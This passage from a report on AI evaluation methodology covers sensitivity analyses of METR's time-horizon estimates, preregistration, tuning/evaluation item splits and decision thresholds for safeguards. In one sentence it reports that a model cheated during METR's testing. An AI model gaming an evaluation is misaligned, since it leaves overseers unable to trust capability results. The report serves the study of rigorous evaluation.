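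The March 2026 analysis from METR meets most of the checklist. It gives the weights and the interval method, identifies which human times were measured and which were estimated, and states that no task is longer than 30 hours. Its appendix shows the alternative curves for 20 AI models, not just the one most sensitive to the choice. Barry also lists changes that mattered little, such as dropping the weights for family size, which moved horizons by less than 10%, and names others that would have required a different statistical model, such as accounting for people's failed attempts. Outsiders, including Nguyen and Fithian, then used METR's public data to test assumptions that METR had not.

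Its main weakness is that Barry ran the alternatives after the regularization mistake came to light. Barry also spent little time on each and warns that some may contain errors. The horizons corrected for noise have no confidence intervals, so readers can see how much the estimate changes, but not the combined uncertainty from the choice of tasks and analysis.

Reporting by AI developers is uneven. OpenAI's document on the August version of GPT-5.6 states the limits of its challenging prompts and includes the self-harm results that disagreed with its experiments on real users. OpenAI's simulation study states which conversations it left out and how rare a failure it can detect. For Anthropic, METR's review gives a range for the speedup and the effect of including unreleased AI models, but outsiders can't test their own alternatives because the company withheld much of the evidence.

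### Choosing convenient alternatives

Analysts who want a particular conclusion can choose alternative assumptions that preserve it. In the invented case, a developer might vary the design effect only from 1 to 1.2 and call the result robust. A critic can also keep adding unlikely assumptions until any result looks worthless.

Preregistration (fixing the analysis before collecting the data) makes this harder. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it best practice in its guidance, and asks evaluators to approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they have access to the AI model. A draft with empty tables commits them to publishing every cell. While they wait for access, they can write the analysis program and test it on simulated results.

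OpenAI's simulation study shows the benefit of registering a prediction. Williams and colleagues had registered theirs, which made the disappointing average result for GPT-5.4 hard to play down.

The network's guidance also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on separate items from those in the final evaluation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Splitting the items this way weakens the evidence about rare failures. If an evaluator has 1,000 items and keeps 250 for the final evaluation, finding no failures puts an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were used. An evaluator who does not need to tune anything should use all the items for the final evaluation.

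Preregistration doesn't guarantee a good list of alternatives, and some problems appear only in the data. METR already had a rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but there was enough cheating to make the other two treatments worth reporting too. Evaluators should add such analyses and label them as later additions. Tipping points and item-level results offer more protection. If a reader considers a design effect of 1.2 too low, the tipping point shows that the conclusion fails at 1.29, and the item-level results let the reader calculate the result for any other value.

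### Ranges too wide for a decision

Even a wide range of defensible results can be useful, depending on the threshold for the decision. The sixteen horizons for Opus 4.6 run from about 5 to 12 hours. If a safeguard became necessary at 4 hours or at 20 hours, the choice of analysis would not affect whether Opus 4.6 needed it, because all sixteen horizons are above 4 and below 20. Sampling error could still change the answer in either case. If the threshold were 8 hours, the answer would depend on the choice of analysis, and a report that gave only METR's standard figure would hide this.

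When the range includes the threshold, the evaluation is inconclusive. The developer should then decide what to do based on how harmful a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. It is best to set a default in advance, for example by requiring the safeguard unless every preregistered analysis gives a result below the threshold. Otherwise, a developer under pressure to release the model could treat an inconclusive result as permission to do so.

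Such a strict default gives evaluators a reason to argue over which analyses belong in the grid, and one far-fetched alternative could block a release. It helps to report the range under assumptions that evaluators can support with evidence separately from the tipping points for assumptions they can't. In the invented case, a pilot study supports the design effect of 3, so it belongs in the range. If the company had no data on spreadsheets in use, it should report the tipping point of 3.3 times and say that it doesn't know whether real requests exceed it.
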